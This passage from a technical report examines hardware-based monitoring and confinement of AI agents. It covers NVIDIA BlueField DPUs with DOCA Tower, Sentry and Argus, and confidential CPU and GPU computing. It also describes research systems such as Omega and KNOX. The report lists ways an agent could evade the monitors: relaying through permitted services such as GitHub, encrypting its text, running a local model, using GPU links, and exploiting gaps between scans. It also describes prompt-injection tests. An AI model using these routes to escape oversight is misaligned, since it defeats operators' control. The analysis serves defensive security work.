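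Other companies sell security software for NVIDIA's cards. F5 documents how to install its Kubernetes traffic proxy on BlueField-3, the previous model. Ozery's *NVIDIA BlueField-Powered Cybersecurity and Acceleration Arrive on NVIDIA Enterprise AI Factory* lists Check Point, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro among the companies whose software is part of an NVIDIA-approved server design. AMD also makes DPUs, under the Pensando name. An operator therefore has some choice of policy software, though not every program runs on every card.

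### Speed of packet rules and speed of inspection

NVIDIA claims that DOCA can enforce network and file policies at up to 800 Gb/s, the full speed of BlueField-4's network interface, which would mean that the checks don't slow the card down. This is plausible for packet rules that run in the card's circuits, but it doesn't show how fast Tower can decrypt and inspect requests.

Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* provides the best available measurements of decryption. Tetrate, which sells products based on Envoy, ran its tests on a BlueField-3 with 16 older Arm cores and a 400 Gb/s connection. It compared standard Envoy, which does all encryption on the Arm cores, with a modified version that uses the card's circuits to encrypt data. A program sent requests as fast as it could, and Envoy answered them itself with fixed-size responses.

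With one core and 5 MB responses, standard Envoy handled 6.6 Gb/s and the modified version handled 13.6 Gb/s. At 13.6 Gb/s per core, handling 800 Gb/s would take about 59 BlueField-3 cores, even if throughput scaled perfectly with the number of cores. BlueField-4 has 64 faster cores, but they also have to run Argus and other services. Tower also has to re-encrypt each request before forwarding it. Tetrate's test didn't include this step because Envoy answered the requests itself.

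The circuits helped less when contents were inspected. With 1 MB responses and no extra rules, the modified version was 47% faster than standard Envoy. With a web application firewall, which checks the body of each request for signs of attack, it was only 11% faster. Tetrate says the firewall runs on the Arm cores, so faster encryption doesn't speed it up. Sentry's inspection of prompts probably has the same problem.

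With all 16 cores in use, the test network reached its limit of about 77 Gb/s, so Tetrate could not measure the card's maximum. For responses between 100 KB and 500 KB, the modified version cut the response time of the slowest 1% of requests by 15% to 26%. Those percentages compare two proxies on the same card and don't measure how much delay a proxy adds.

Opening connections has a separate cost. Bhamidipati and Inavolu measured how many encrypted connections per second the web server Nginx could accept on a Marvell CN106x DPU, with and without its encryption circuits:

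| Cores | Software only | With encryption circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 3,998 |
| 2 | 1,266 | 7,620 |
| 8 | 4,953 | 19,512 |
| 12 | 7,225 | 20,426 |
| 22 | 14,100 | 20,426 |

The circuits gave a fivefold gain with one core but less than a 1.5-fold gain with 22. The total stopped rising after 12 cores, so something else had become the limit. These figures are for Nginx. The MCP proxy still encrypted data in software at the time, so its performance could be quite different.

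For a network card that monitors agents' requests, computing power is probably a tighter limit than bandwidth. Suppose each agent sends the model 100,000 tokens of context, or roughly 400 KB of text, every ten seconds. NVIDIA says one rack can support about 11,000 agents, which together would send only about 3.5 Gb/s. But they would make 1,100 requests a second, containing 110 million tokens. An AI model that had to read every request in full before letting it through would need far more computing power than a network card has. Most of each request repeats the agent's previous one, so a practical monitor would check only the new text, or a sample.

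According to Help Net Security, NVIDIA also claims that Sentry on BlueField-4 can increase the number of agents a system supports by up to 20%, presumably because the host no longer spends processor time on security. Akamai's *Protecting AI Factories* promises "zero performance overhead" for its network rules on BlueField. Both are vendors' claims, and they concern only the host. The card still has to do the work, and the operator has to buy the card.

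### What is shipping

NVIDIA said on 21 October 2026 that the OpenShell Reference Architecture was available. A reference architecture is a recommended combination of hardware and software, so its release doesn't mean that every part is on sale or that anyone has run the whole system in production. The parts were at different stages:

| Part | Stage |
|---|---|
| BlueField-3 | Shipping, with proxies from several vendors |
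| Vera Rubin systems with BlueField-4 | Production shipments due to start in autumn 2026, according to NVIDIA |
| STX storage systems with BlueField-4 | Expected from partners in the second half of 2026, according to NVIDIA |
| DOCA Vault | Proof of concept in mid-2026, according to WWT |
| Sentry | Part of the reference architecture that NVIDIA called available in October 2026 |
| Bhamidipati and Inavolu's MCP proxy | Laboratory set-up, with tool servers listed by hand |
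| NGINX Plus on Marvell OCTEON | Published blueprint that Marvell calls "production-ready", without measurements |

The easiest way for a company to confine agents with a DPU today is therefore to use ordinary firewall rules or a standard proxy on BlueField-3. Inspecting prompts and tool calls on BlueField-4 is much newer, and the public evidence for it consists mainly of NVIDIA's descriptions.

### Is it the agent's only path?

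NVIDIA's claim that Sentry controls the agent's only path to the model depends on how the operator has wired and configured the servers, so it can be true of the reference architecture but false of a particular data centre. Even when it is true, the agent may be able to use a permitted path for something the policy forbids.

The hardest case to control is an agent reaching a blocked model through a permitted service. Suppose the policy blocks all outside models but allows an agent to post comments on GitHub. Someone elsewhere could run a program that copies those comments to an outside model and posts the answers as replies. The DPU would handle only connections to GitHub, which the policy allows. Tower could detect odd text in the comments, but only if its rules or models cover it, and the agent could encrypt the text first. Search tools, shared documents and domain name lookups can relay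 data in similar ways. An operator can reduce the risk by allowing fewer services and limiting what the agent may write to each.

Tower also cannot decrypt traffic from programs that use certificate pinning. Such a program accepts only a particular certificate or key, so it rejects the substitute that Tower presents and the connection fails. The operator then has to block the program or exempt its traffic from decryption. With an exemption, the DPU can still record the destination, timing and amount of data, but not the contents. Exemptions should therefore name a specific program and destination, since an exemption for a whole cloud provider would cover any server that an attacker rents there.

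Management networks are easy to overlook. Most servers have a small management controller that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. The controller has its own network port, and traffic through that port usually bypasses the DPU. An attacker on the host who can reach the controller through the server's internal connections may also be able to reach the management network. The DPU has its own management port too, which NVIDIA's Astra design uses to program the network rules. Anyone who gains administrator access there can change the rules without attacking the host. Operators need to isolate both management networks from agents and from each other.

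GPU links also bypass the DPU. According to WWT, NVLink, which connects GPUs within a rack, doesn't pass through it, and InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI training, runs through the ConnectX-9 cards. An agent on a server without GPUs can't use these links, but one that runs training jobs might be able to use them to pass data to a program on another server with weaker network rules. Astra can limit which servers exchange data through the ConnectX-9 cards, but NVLink needs its own controls.

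Finally, the agent may not need a network to reach a model. If the operator runs both on the same server, the requests never leave the machine. The OpenShell architecture also covers desktop systems such as DGX Spark, where running both on one computer is a large part of the appeal. Even on a server meant only for agents, an agent could download a small open model and run it on the CPU. The download would cross the DPU, where a rule could block it. Once the model is on the machine, running it creates no network traffic, so a DPU could detect it only by examining the host's memory.

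## Reading host memory from a network card and stopping an agent

Network cards routinely fetch outgoing data straight from the server's memory, a method called direct memory access (DMA). A DPU can use DMA to read the kernel's records of what is running. These records list a model that an agent has started locally, even if that model never uses the network. NVIDIA's program for this is DOCA Argus.

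### From hypervisors to network cards

Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum described this kind of memory introspection in 2003, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. A break-in detector installed on a server had detailed information, but an intruder could switch it off. Monitoring the network instead kept the detector safer but gave it much less information. Garfinkel and Rosenblum ran the server in a virtual machine and put the detector outside it, where it could read the virtual machine's memory but programs inside couldn't reach it.

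In one check, the detector compared two lists of running processes. It built one by reading memory and got the other by querying the virtual machine's operating system. If a process appeared only in the list from memory, someone had probably altered the operating system to hide it.

Like a hypervisor, a DPU runs separately from the system it monitors, but it has less control. It can't read the CPU's registers, and it can't pause the host while reading memory or deciding whether to allow an operation.

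### How Argus rebuilds the process list

Memory is a long row of bytes with no labels, so Argus needs a map of the kernel's data structures. The map differs between kernel versions because developers add and rearrange fields. Based on NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* and the way Linux organises its memory, a scan goes roughly like this:

1. Argus identifies the host's kernel version and loads or generates a matching map. The map contains kernel symbols, which are the names and addresses of the main data structures, and the position of each field.
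2. Argus reads the relevant parts of memory by DMA. The kernel's pointers hold virtual addresses, so Argus has to do the translation to physical addresses that the CPU normally does.
3. It rebuilds the list of processes by following pointers from one process record to the next.
4. It follows other pointers from each record to the process's open files and network connections.
5. It compares the SHA-256 hash of each executable and library with an approved list.
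6. A policy engine discards routine activity and reports the rest as events, which are for information, or alerts, which need investigation.

In simplified pseudocode, step 3 looks like this:

```
record = FIRST_PROCESS               # address from the kernel symbols
repeat:
    pid  = read(record + PID_OFFSET)
    name = read(record + NAME_OFFSET)
    add (pid, name) to the process list
    record = the record that this one points to
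until record = FIRST_PROCESS
```

If `PID_OFFSET` is wrong by a few bytes, Argus reads a different field and the list is nonsense.

A coding agent's container might have approved copies of Python, Git and the Go compiler. If the agent downloads and runs another compiled program, Argus raises a high-severity alert called "Foreign Binary Executed". It also raises alerts for hidden processes and for reverse shells, in which a process takes its input from a remote computer.

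### Why coding agents are hard to profile

NVIDIA's approach relies on containers started from the same image behaving alike. That is reasonable for a model server, which may run the same few programs for months, but not for a coding agent. When the agent runs `go test`, Go compiles the project's tests into a new executable and runs it. A list made in advance can't contain that executable's hash, so every test run could raise a high-severity alert. The operator could ignore alerts from the test programs' folder, but then a malicious program could run from there unnoticed.

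Scripts cause the opposite problem. As with Vault, a harmful Python script gets past the approved list because the program running it, Python, is approved. Argus can also compare a program's command-line arguments with the expected ones, but a coding agent runs Python with different arguments all day. A more recent release lets operators give different containers different approved lists, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*. An operator could apply a strict list to the model server and a looser one to the agents.

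Argus can report commands from the bash shell, and it raises an alert if someone clears or disables the shell's history. If it takes the commands from that history, as memory-analysis tools commonly do, it would miss many of an agent's commands, because by default bash keeps no history when another program starts it to run a single command. The process list would still show that bash had started, along with its arguments.

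### What a scan can miss

A Linux kernel hook runs every time a program performs the operation it covers. Argus instead scans memory repeatedly, with a delay that the operator sets, so a short-lived process can start and finish between scans. If scans are T seconds apart and a process lasts d seconds, where d is less than T, the chance of catching it is about

d / T

With one scan a second, Argus would catch a process that lasts 50 milliseconds only about 5% of the time. Scanning more often helps but uses more of the DPU's processing time. The kernel also keeps changing its records during a scan, so Argus may read part of an old record and part of a new one.

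An attacker who controls the host's kernel can change the records that Argus reads in host memory. In that case, NVIDIA's description of host memory as "the authoritative source of truth for system activity" is too strong. Argus can detect some attempts at hiding, but it still relies on memory being partly accurate. It also can't read memory that the processor has encrypted to keep other devices out.

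The network connection events in NVIDIA's guide all concern TCP, so they don't cover most domain-name lookups. Argus also monitors only as many processes, threads and open files as the operator allows. It reports when it reaches one of these limits, and the operator should investigate in case something is starting processes to overload the monitor.

### Requirements and changes since release 3.0

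For release 3.0, NVIDIA listed support only for Linux hosts with x86-64 processors and four-level paging, and had tested virtual machines only with KVM. Some newer servers use five levels of address-translation tables, and administrators had to switch them back to four before using Argus. Administrators also had to regenerate the kernel map after every kernel update.

NVIDIA has since removed several of these limits:

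| Requirement | Release 3.0 | October 2026 guide and recent release notes |
|---|---|---|
| Host processor | x86-64 | x86 and Arm64 |
| Paging | Four levels | Five-level support added in release 3.1 |
| Host operating system | Linux | Linux |
| Virtual machines | Tested only with KVM | Tested only with KVM |
| DPU | BlueField-2 or later | BlueField-3 or later |
| Kernel map | Administrator regenerates it after an update | Argus generates it automatically, with a manual fallback |

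Arm support in Argus matters because Sentry's reference design runs agents on NVIDIA's Arm-based Vera CPUs. NVIDIA first added it as a beta feature for its older Grace processors, then extended it in release 3.2.1. The Argus guide now lists Arm64 without the beta label, which should include Vera. But NVIDIA's mid-2026 release notes mention Vera only in connection with software that deploys programs to DPUs, not Argus. The guide also gives a device name for setting up BlueField-3 but none for BlueField-4. Argus may well work on the new hardware, but a buyer should ask NVIDIA which combinations of CPU and DPU it has tested.

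NVIDIA's release 3.2 notes announced support for Microsoft's Hyper-V and VMware's ESXi, but the current guide still says NVIDIA has tested only KVM-based hypervisors. Kata Containers need a special DPU setting.

The requirement that weakens security most is relaxing or disabling the IOMMU, which normally restricts what devices can read. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, a host that runs virtual machines must put the IOMMU in passthrough mode, and a host without them must either do the same or turn the IOMMU off. Passthrough mode lets the host's own devices read memory without this restriction. Argus needs that access, but a malicious or faulty card in the same server could use it too.

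The IOMMU setting is also on the host. In NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), the operator treats the host as untrusted and manages the DPU over a separate network. An attacker who controls the host's kernel might still be able to change the IOMMU's tables and block Argus from reading memory. Argus can report problems with memory access, so operators should treat a sudden loss of data from a server as a possible attack.

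Argus reports command-line arguments and shell commands, which can contain passwords or customers' names, although NVIDIA said in an earlier guide that Argus protects privacy because it extracts information only from kernel structures. Argus also needs permission to read all of the host's memory, so only NVIDIA's software limits what it collects. An attacker who took over the DPU could read far more than Argus does.

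### From an alert to a quarantine

Argus detects problems but doesn't block anything itself. Lockwood describes it as reporting to an external security platform, whereas DOCA Vault and DOCA Flow can enforce rules on files and network traffic. Stopping an agent therefore takes at least one other component.

The security company TrendAI connects Argus to Vault. TrendAI's *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA* lists several responses, from blocking one file to cutting a whole workload off from its data. An agent whose behaviour is suspicious but unconfirmed can be limited to reading files. Read-only access lets the agent continue part of its task during an investigation, whereas a mistaken quarantine could ruin hours of work. The agent can still read secrets, so the operator may need to restrict its network access as well.

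Sentry can also use AI models to score an agent's conversations. One way to build such a behavioural classifier is to record many normal runs and train a model on the usual sequences of requests and tool calls. The classifier then scores how unusual or harmful each new request appears, and the operator sets the threshold that triggers a response. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more legitimate ones. NVIDIA does not appear to have published thresholds or error rates for Sentry's classifiers.

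An operator could combine the two kinds of evidence, for example by holding a request for review when the classifier score is high and quarantining the agent when there is also a "Foreign Binary Executed" alert. According to Hardwareluxx, Sentry can respond to a violation by blocking access or interrupting the agent's communication. To cut off one agent on a shared server, the DPU needs data showing which connections belong to that agent. Argus can provide this because it links connections to processes and containers. Without it, the DPU might have to cut off every agent on the server.

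### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each of which makes 1,000 requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If nearly all the requests are harmless, the number of false alarms is

10,000 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 per day

If reviewing an alarm takes five minutes, the company needs about 833 hours of review a day, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. If 10 requests a day are harmful and the classifier catches them all, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so reviewers may stop reading the alarms carefully.

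Automatic quarantine would avoid the review queue but interrupt a lot of work. If the errors are independent, the chance that an agent triggers at least one false alarm in a day is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Most of the company's agents would therefore be cut off at least once a day. Limiting false alarms to 10 a day across all the agents would require an error rate of one in a million.

Requiring two separate signals before a quarantine would reduce false alarms, though probably by less than multiplying their false-alarm rates suggests. Two independent checks that each raise false alarms on 0.1% of requests would both do so on only one in a million, but a single unusual, legitimate task could trigger both. For example, when an agent installs a new compiler, the classifier might flag its requests, and the compiler's hash would be missing from the approved list. Requiring both signals would also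 miss attacks that trigger only one, such as a harmful Python script.

### What "milliseconds" leaves out

NVIDIA says Sentry can "quarantine agents in milliseconds". It does not appear to have published a test method for this claim, and it hasn't said whether the time is measured from the agent's first harmful action, the alert, or the decision to quarantine. Updating a rule in the DPU's switch could plausibly take milliseconds, but detection may take much longer if it has to wait for Argus's next scan or for a classifier to process a long conversation.

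Even a few milliseconds can be too long. If the whole response takes 5 milliseconds and data is leaving at BlueField-4's full speed of 800 gigabits per second, the amount that gets out is

800,000,000,000 bits per second × 0.005 seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500,000,000 bytes

That is 500 MB, which could include a company's entire source code. It is an upper bound, because a single agent would rarely have the whole connection to itself. With a speed limit of 1 gigabit per second, the same delay would let out 625 KB. Speed limits therefore help protect large collections of data, but not a password, which fits in one network packet.

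A proxy that checks each request before forwarding it avoids this loss, because a refused request never leaves. DOCA Tower can work this way, and an extra 5 milliseconds would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for each reply from its model. A check that runs after a request is sent can only prevent further loss. Operators should therefore hold requests that could cause permanent harm, such as uploads to a new destination, until they are checked, and use slower monitoring to find patterns across many requests.

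NVIDIA hasn't published a method for its other speed claim either. When it launched Argus in 2025, NVIDIA said the software detected threats "up to 1,000x faster than existing agentless solutions", meaning products that don't install software on the monitored server. It repeated the figure in 2026, comparing Argus with "software-only agentless approaches", but didn't name the products, the threats or the test conditions. Without those details, a buyer can learn little from the ratio. If the slower product scanned a copy of the server's disk once a day, a product 1,000 times faster could still take 86 seconds to detect a threat.

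### What keeps running after a quarantine

Cutting an agent's network connection doesn't stop programs it has already started. If the agent has started a script that deletes old backups from the server's local disk, blocking the agent's route to its model prevents the model from choosing another step, but the script continues deleting without it. A rule on one server's DPU also won't stop any job the agent has started on a cloud service or any task it has given to another agent.

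| Response | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Limit file access to reading | Changes to files that Vault controls | Reading files, sending data, changes to local disks |
| Block the route to a remote model | New instructions from that model | Programs the agent has already started |
| Block all traffic through the DPU | Sending data through the DPU | Local programs, and connections that bypass the DPU |
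| Pause the agent's virtual machine | All the agent's programs inside it | Jobs on other machines |
| Turn off the server | Everything on the server, including other agents' work | Jobs on other machines |

Some connections, such as GPU links, bypass the DPU. WWT says Argus can still collect information about InfiniBand traffic that doesn't cross the DPU, but this doesn't block the traffic.

If the host's kernel is still trustworthy, it can kill the agent's processes, or the hypervisor can pause the virtual machine. Otherwise the operator may have to turn off the server through its management controller. Shutting down the server destroys evidence in memory, including programs that were never written to disk. The operator could first block the network and let Argus collect evidence, but that gives a destructive program more time to run. If the agent is deleting files, stopping it quickly is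 probably worth losing some of the evidence.

The operator also needs to cancel the agent's access tokens, stop its jobs on other machines, and check for unfinished work. An agent disconnected halfway through updating a customer database may leave some records in the old format and some in the new one, so even after a justified quarantine, people may have to repair the system.

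## Encrypted memory on CPUs and GPUs

Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA are processor features that run a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, so the hypervisor can't read its memory. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. The cloud provider can still start, pause and stop it.

### Keeping the hypervisor out

With TDX, Intel software called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. It runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter. The module, instead of the hypervisor, controls the table that translates the virtual machine's private addresses, so the hypervisor has to go through the module to add or remove a page. The processor also encrypts the private memory with a key that the host's software never has.

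SEV-SNP also encrypts each virtual machine's memory, but it leaves the translation table with the hypervisor and checks the result. A second table, the reverse map table, records which virtual machine owns each page of the server's memory and at which guest address. After translating a guest address g into an address h in the server's memory, the processor allows the access only if

owner(h) = this virtual machine, and recorded guest address(h) = g

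Suppose a policy checker keeps its current rules on one memory page and an older, looser set on another. A dishonest provider might try to swap the two by editing the hypervisor's table. The recorded addresses would no longer match, so the processor would block the access.

Arm CCA divides memory between a "normal world", which contains the ordinary operating system and hypervisor, and a "realm world" for confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. The hardware blocks normal-world software from realm memory. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor checks what it does to a realm. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor at about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor that realms no longer have to trust. The smaller amount of trusted code makes it easier,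 though still hard, to meet Anderson's third test, that people can analyse the mechanism completely.

| Feature | Trusted software that controls or checks memory | Use with a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The TDX module | Researchers have measured it with NVIDIA's H100 and B200 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's security firmware | Researchers have measured it with the H100 |
| Arm CCA | The Realm Management Monitor | Needs an extension; no commercial CCA hardware was available in April 2026, according to Abdollahi and colleagues |

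### A prompt's route to the GPU and back

Most large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a TEE on the CPU does not necessarily protect data in the memory of a GPU it uses. The GPU therefore needs its own confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100. When the virtual machine starts using the GPU, the driver in the virtual machine checks the GPU's identity and firmware through attestation and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU.

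Suppose a company runs a coding agent and its model on a rented server with TDX and NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced which paths such a system encrypts. The prompt would take this route:

1. The developer's request arrives over an encrypted web connection that ends inside the virtual machine, so the host handles only ciphertext.
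2. The harness builds the prompt. The CPU works on readable text internally but encrypts the text whenever it writes it to the memory chips.
3. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the prompt with AES-GCM, a method that also detects tampering, and places the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer" in memory that the host can read.
4. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the link between a CPU and its expansion cards, and decrypts it.
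5. The driver sends the commands that start the model's calculations to a control processor on the GPU, over a separate encrypted channel.
6. The GPU runs the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink.
7. The GPU encrypts the tokens it has produced and returns them through a bounce buffer. The driver decrypts them, and the harness reads the tool call.

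The GPU also has to prevent the host from accessing data in GPU memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) explains that a confidential GPU rejects requests from outside its secure channel, including the host's.

This protection covers only the parts that the company puts inside it. If the agent stores its conversation history in a database on an ordinary virtual machine, the provider can read the history. Forough and colleagues warn that protecting the model doesn't automatically protect an agent's stored memory, its tools or its messages to other agents.

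### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid compared the same server with and without confidential mode:

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned serving software | Under 1% |
| One GPU, unmodified serving software | About 35% to 39% |
| Large model on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

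Software makes such a difference because the CPU must send the GPU an instruction to start each calculation. Confidential mode increased the time for one such instruction from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a model producing text, with about 181 of these instructions per step. Confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded all the instructions as one "CUDA graph" that the GPU could run in one go, the slowdown fell to 4%.

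The largest slowdowns also affected workloads with long prompts and short replies, because GPUs that share a model exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process a prompt. Agents often work this way, since a harness may send tens of thousands of tokens and get back one short tool call. Servers can reduce the problem by storing and reusing the processed form of earlier context, but a company should test with its own agents before it plans for a 3% slowdown.

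All the figures come from one server. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures. They did not test whether the protection withstands attack. Comparable measurements for NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs don't appear to be public.

Earlier results for the H100 were often worse. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that confidential mode cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter model by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model by 17%. The wait for the first token grew by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. These tests used different models, software and loads from the B200 tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer chip.

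### Why the policy checker needs its own boundary

A TEE protects the agent and its policy checker from the host, but it doesn't limit what the agent does or protect the checker from the agent. If both run under one kernel in the same confidential virtual machine, a tool that gains administrator rights there can rewrite the checker. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the processor decrypts the memory for any code inside the virtual machine that can access it.

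Researchers have tried three ways to separate the agent from other components: privilege levels within one virtual machine, the guest kernel's own controls, and separate virtual machines.

### Omega: privilege levels inside one virtual machine

Bodea and colleagues built a platform called Omega on SEV-SNP and the H100. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine proved slow and expensive. Each took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's design allows only about 500 on a server. Omega instead runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them using SEV-SNP's privilege levels, which determine which pages of memory a piece of code may access:

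- Level 0 contains a small monitor that sets the permissions of the other levels.
- Level 1 contains the platform and the policy checker.
- Level 2 contains the agents and the model service.

An agent at level 2 can't alter the checker at level 1. It also has no direct network access, so every tool call and every message to another agent has to go through the checker. This design addresses Anderson's first two tests, that the check must be tamper-proof and always invoked.

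Omega assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the storage. It treats models, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has checked their identity and contents. Its threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and attempts to make the service unavailable.

Omega's rules concern tool calls. In one test, hidden text told a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. This rule, adapted from the paper, prevents the second purchase:

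```
p :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, servers_allowlist)
     ∧ functionIs("buy_item") ∧ le(numCalls("buy_item"), 1)
```

One rule allows the agent to call `buy_item` on an approved server, but only once. Omega translates such rules into Rego, the policy language that NVIDIA's DOCA Tower also uses.

Bodea and colleagues tested five types of attack, with 20 user prompts for each and ten runs. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one. For one type, a hidden instruction to the agent to add $1,000 to a bank transfer, they assumed that the user would notice the wrong amount and refuse to confirm it. They also wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, so although the result is good evidence that the checker applies its rules, it is weak evidence that a company's policy would cover an attack nobody had anticipated.

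The policy also helped the agent make correct tool calls. The strongest model tested made the correct call 99% of the time normally and 71% when its context contained malicious text. Enabling the policy raised the latter figure to 81%, because the model could try something else after receiving the refusal message. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's reply.

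The biggest gap is that the prototype didn't include the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues separately measured how long switching between levels takes and estimated that it would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes, which seems plausible. But when they ran the attacks, the barrier between the agents and the checker existed only in the design. Without that barrier, Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than separate confidential virtual machines, but 36% more than ordinary containers with an unprotected GPU.

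### KNOX: kernel controls inside the TEE

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that would let regulators test an agent without access to the model's weights. It runs on TDX and the H100. Before the agent reads any outside text, a planning model receives the user's request and lists the tool calls the task should need. A second model then carries out the task. A monitor compares each tool call with the next one on the list and blocks the call if its tool, arguments or position in the list differ.

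The monitor can't observe what a tool's code does once it is running. Duddu and colleagues ran 100 tests in which an agent tried to make forbidden system calls. The monitor alone stopped 74%. It caught every attempt made through a tool call, but only 48% of the attempts made by code already running inside a tool failed. Adding seccomp and Landlock, the Linux controls that restrict system calls and file access, stopped every attempt. An agent in a TEE therefore needs much the same kernel controls as one outside it.

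KNOX's monitor shares a virtual machine with the agent, so a tool that took over the guest kernel could presumably attack the monitor too. The fixed list of tool calls is also a poor fit for coding agents, which choose their next step after seeing the test results. Duddu and colleagues used simulated tools that returned placeholder responses, so the experiments don't show how often the list would block useful work. KNOX's checks and records added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE itself.

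### AgenTEE: separate realms on a phone

Abdollahi and colleagues designed AgenTEE for phones and other personal devices with Arm CCA. It puts the agent, the model and each third-party app in separate realms. Two realms exchange messages through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read. Each company checks its own realm through attestation before sending it secrets such as model weights.

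AgenTEE's threat model differs from Omega's. The companies that supply the agent, the model and the apps don't trust one another or the phone's operating system, but users trust their own phones. AgenTEE mainly protects the companies' secrets, and the operating system still handles what the user types. AgenTEE also prevents the phone's owner from inspecting the agent, which could be a problem if the agent misbehaves.

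Separate realms would suit a policy checker. A bank's realm could hold the access token and check every payment the agent requests. Even if the agent took over its own realm's kernel, it couldn't change the bank's code. But AgenTEE has no rules about which requests a message may contain, so someone would have to add the checker.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a travel planner on a prototype board that imitates CCA. Requests took about 4% to 5% longer than with ordinary processes. But the board ran the models without a GPU and took between one and a half and eight minutes for each reply, so passing messages between realms would account for little of the total time. That share could be larger on faster hardware. The tests also covered only the exchange between an agent and a model, without any third-party apps.

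### What a GPU can enforce

A GPU in confidential mode controls who may read its memory, but it has no built-in rules about an agent's actions. It processes a tool call that reads a file and one that deletes it in the same way, as sequences of tokens. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode also turns off detailed profiling and some precise timers to prevent leaks. A monitor therefore can't use them to work out what the model is doing.

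Software on the GPU or next to it could still restrict what the model writes. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Token masking changes the scores first:

new score(k) = old score(k), if the policy allows token k at this point
new score(k) = −∞, otherwise

A score of minus infinity becomes a probability of zero, so the model can't produce that token.

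*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes using this method to enforce policy on agents. The system would convert the policy into a table of states, each with a list of permitted next tokens. In Sharma's example, a regulator cuts the maximum dose of vincristine, a cancer drug, from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Under the new table, the model can't write a number above 0.75 in the dose field. An ordinary filter would have to catch the wrong dose after the model wrote it.

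The method controls only the form of the output. Sharma acknowledges that a permitted dose can still harm a patient taking a drug that interacts with it. A coding agent whose mask forbids `git push` could write a script that uploads the code another way. Masking also requires control over the software that runs the model, which companies renting access to someone else's model usually don't have.

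Sharma's paper is inconsistent about where the masking happens. The architecture diagram shows an untrusted GPU sending its scores to a checker in the CPU's TEE, but the threat discussion puts the masking on the GPU. If the GPU is untrusted, the provider could read the prompts there. If the GPU does the masking, it needs confidential mode so that the provider can't remove the mask.

The location also affects speed. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per score, each step produces 300 KB of scores for one agent, or 30 MB for 100 agents served together. Asad and Grunseid measured roughly 10 GB per second between a protected CPU and GPU, and at that rate moving 30 MB takes about 3 milliseconds. A mask needs only one bit per token, or about 2 MB for all 100 agents, so sending the masks to the GPU takes much less time than sending the scores to the CPU.

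Sharma's target is less than 1 millisecond per check, but there are no measurements yet. Sharma says the design still needs testing on production SEV-SNP hardware. A formal check of the design's logic found no way for a forbidden action to get through, but it used a very small model, with 324 states and three possible actions, and did not test working software.

### Encrypted memory against memory introspection

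DOCA Argus, NVIDIA's monitoring program for DPUs, reads a server's memory to identify which programs are running. A confidential virtual machine is designed to block such access. Bodea and colleagues list direct memory access to the virtual machine among the attacks that its hardware protection stops.

Argus would fail at the start of its scan, because the guest kernel's process records and address tables are both in private memory. Depending on the processor, Argus would get either an error or ciphertext. Relaxing the host's IOMMU, as Argus requires, wouldn't help, because the TEE is designed to withstand a host that changes its own settings. There appears to be no public test of Argus on a confidential virtual machine, but if Argus could read the private memory, the TEE's main protection would have failed.

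DOCA Tower, the proxy that inspects agents' traffic on the DPU, can read requests only if the software in the virtual machine accepts its certificate. If the customer allows this, whoever runs the DPU can read every prompt, which defeats much of the purpose of encrypting the memory. Otherwise, the proxy can inspect only the destination, timing and amount of traffic, although Duddu and colleagues cite research that identified an agent's tasks and tool calls from timing alone.

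| | Readable memory with a DPU monitor | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reads the agent's code and tokens | Possible | Blocked, under the stated threat model |
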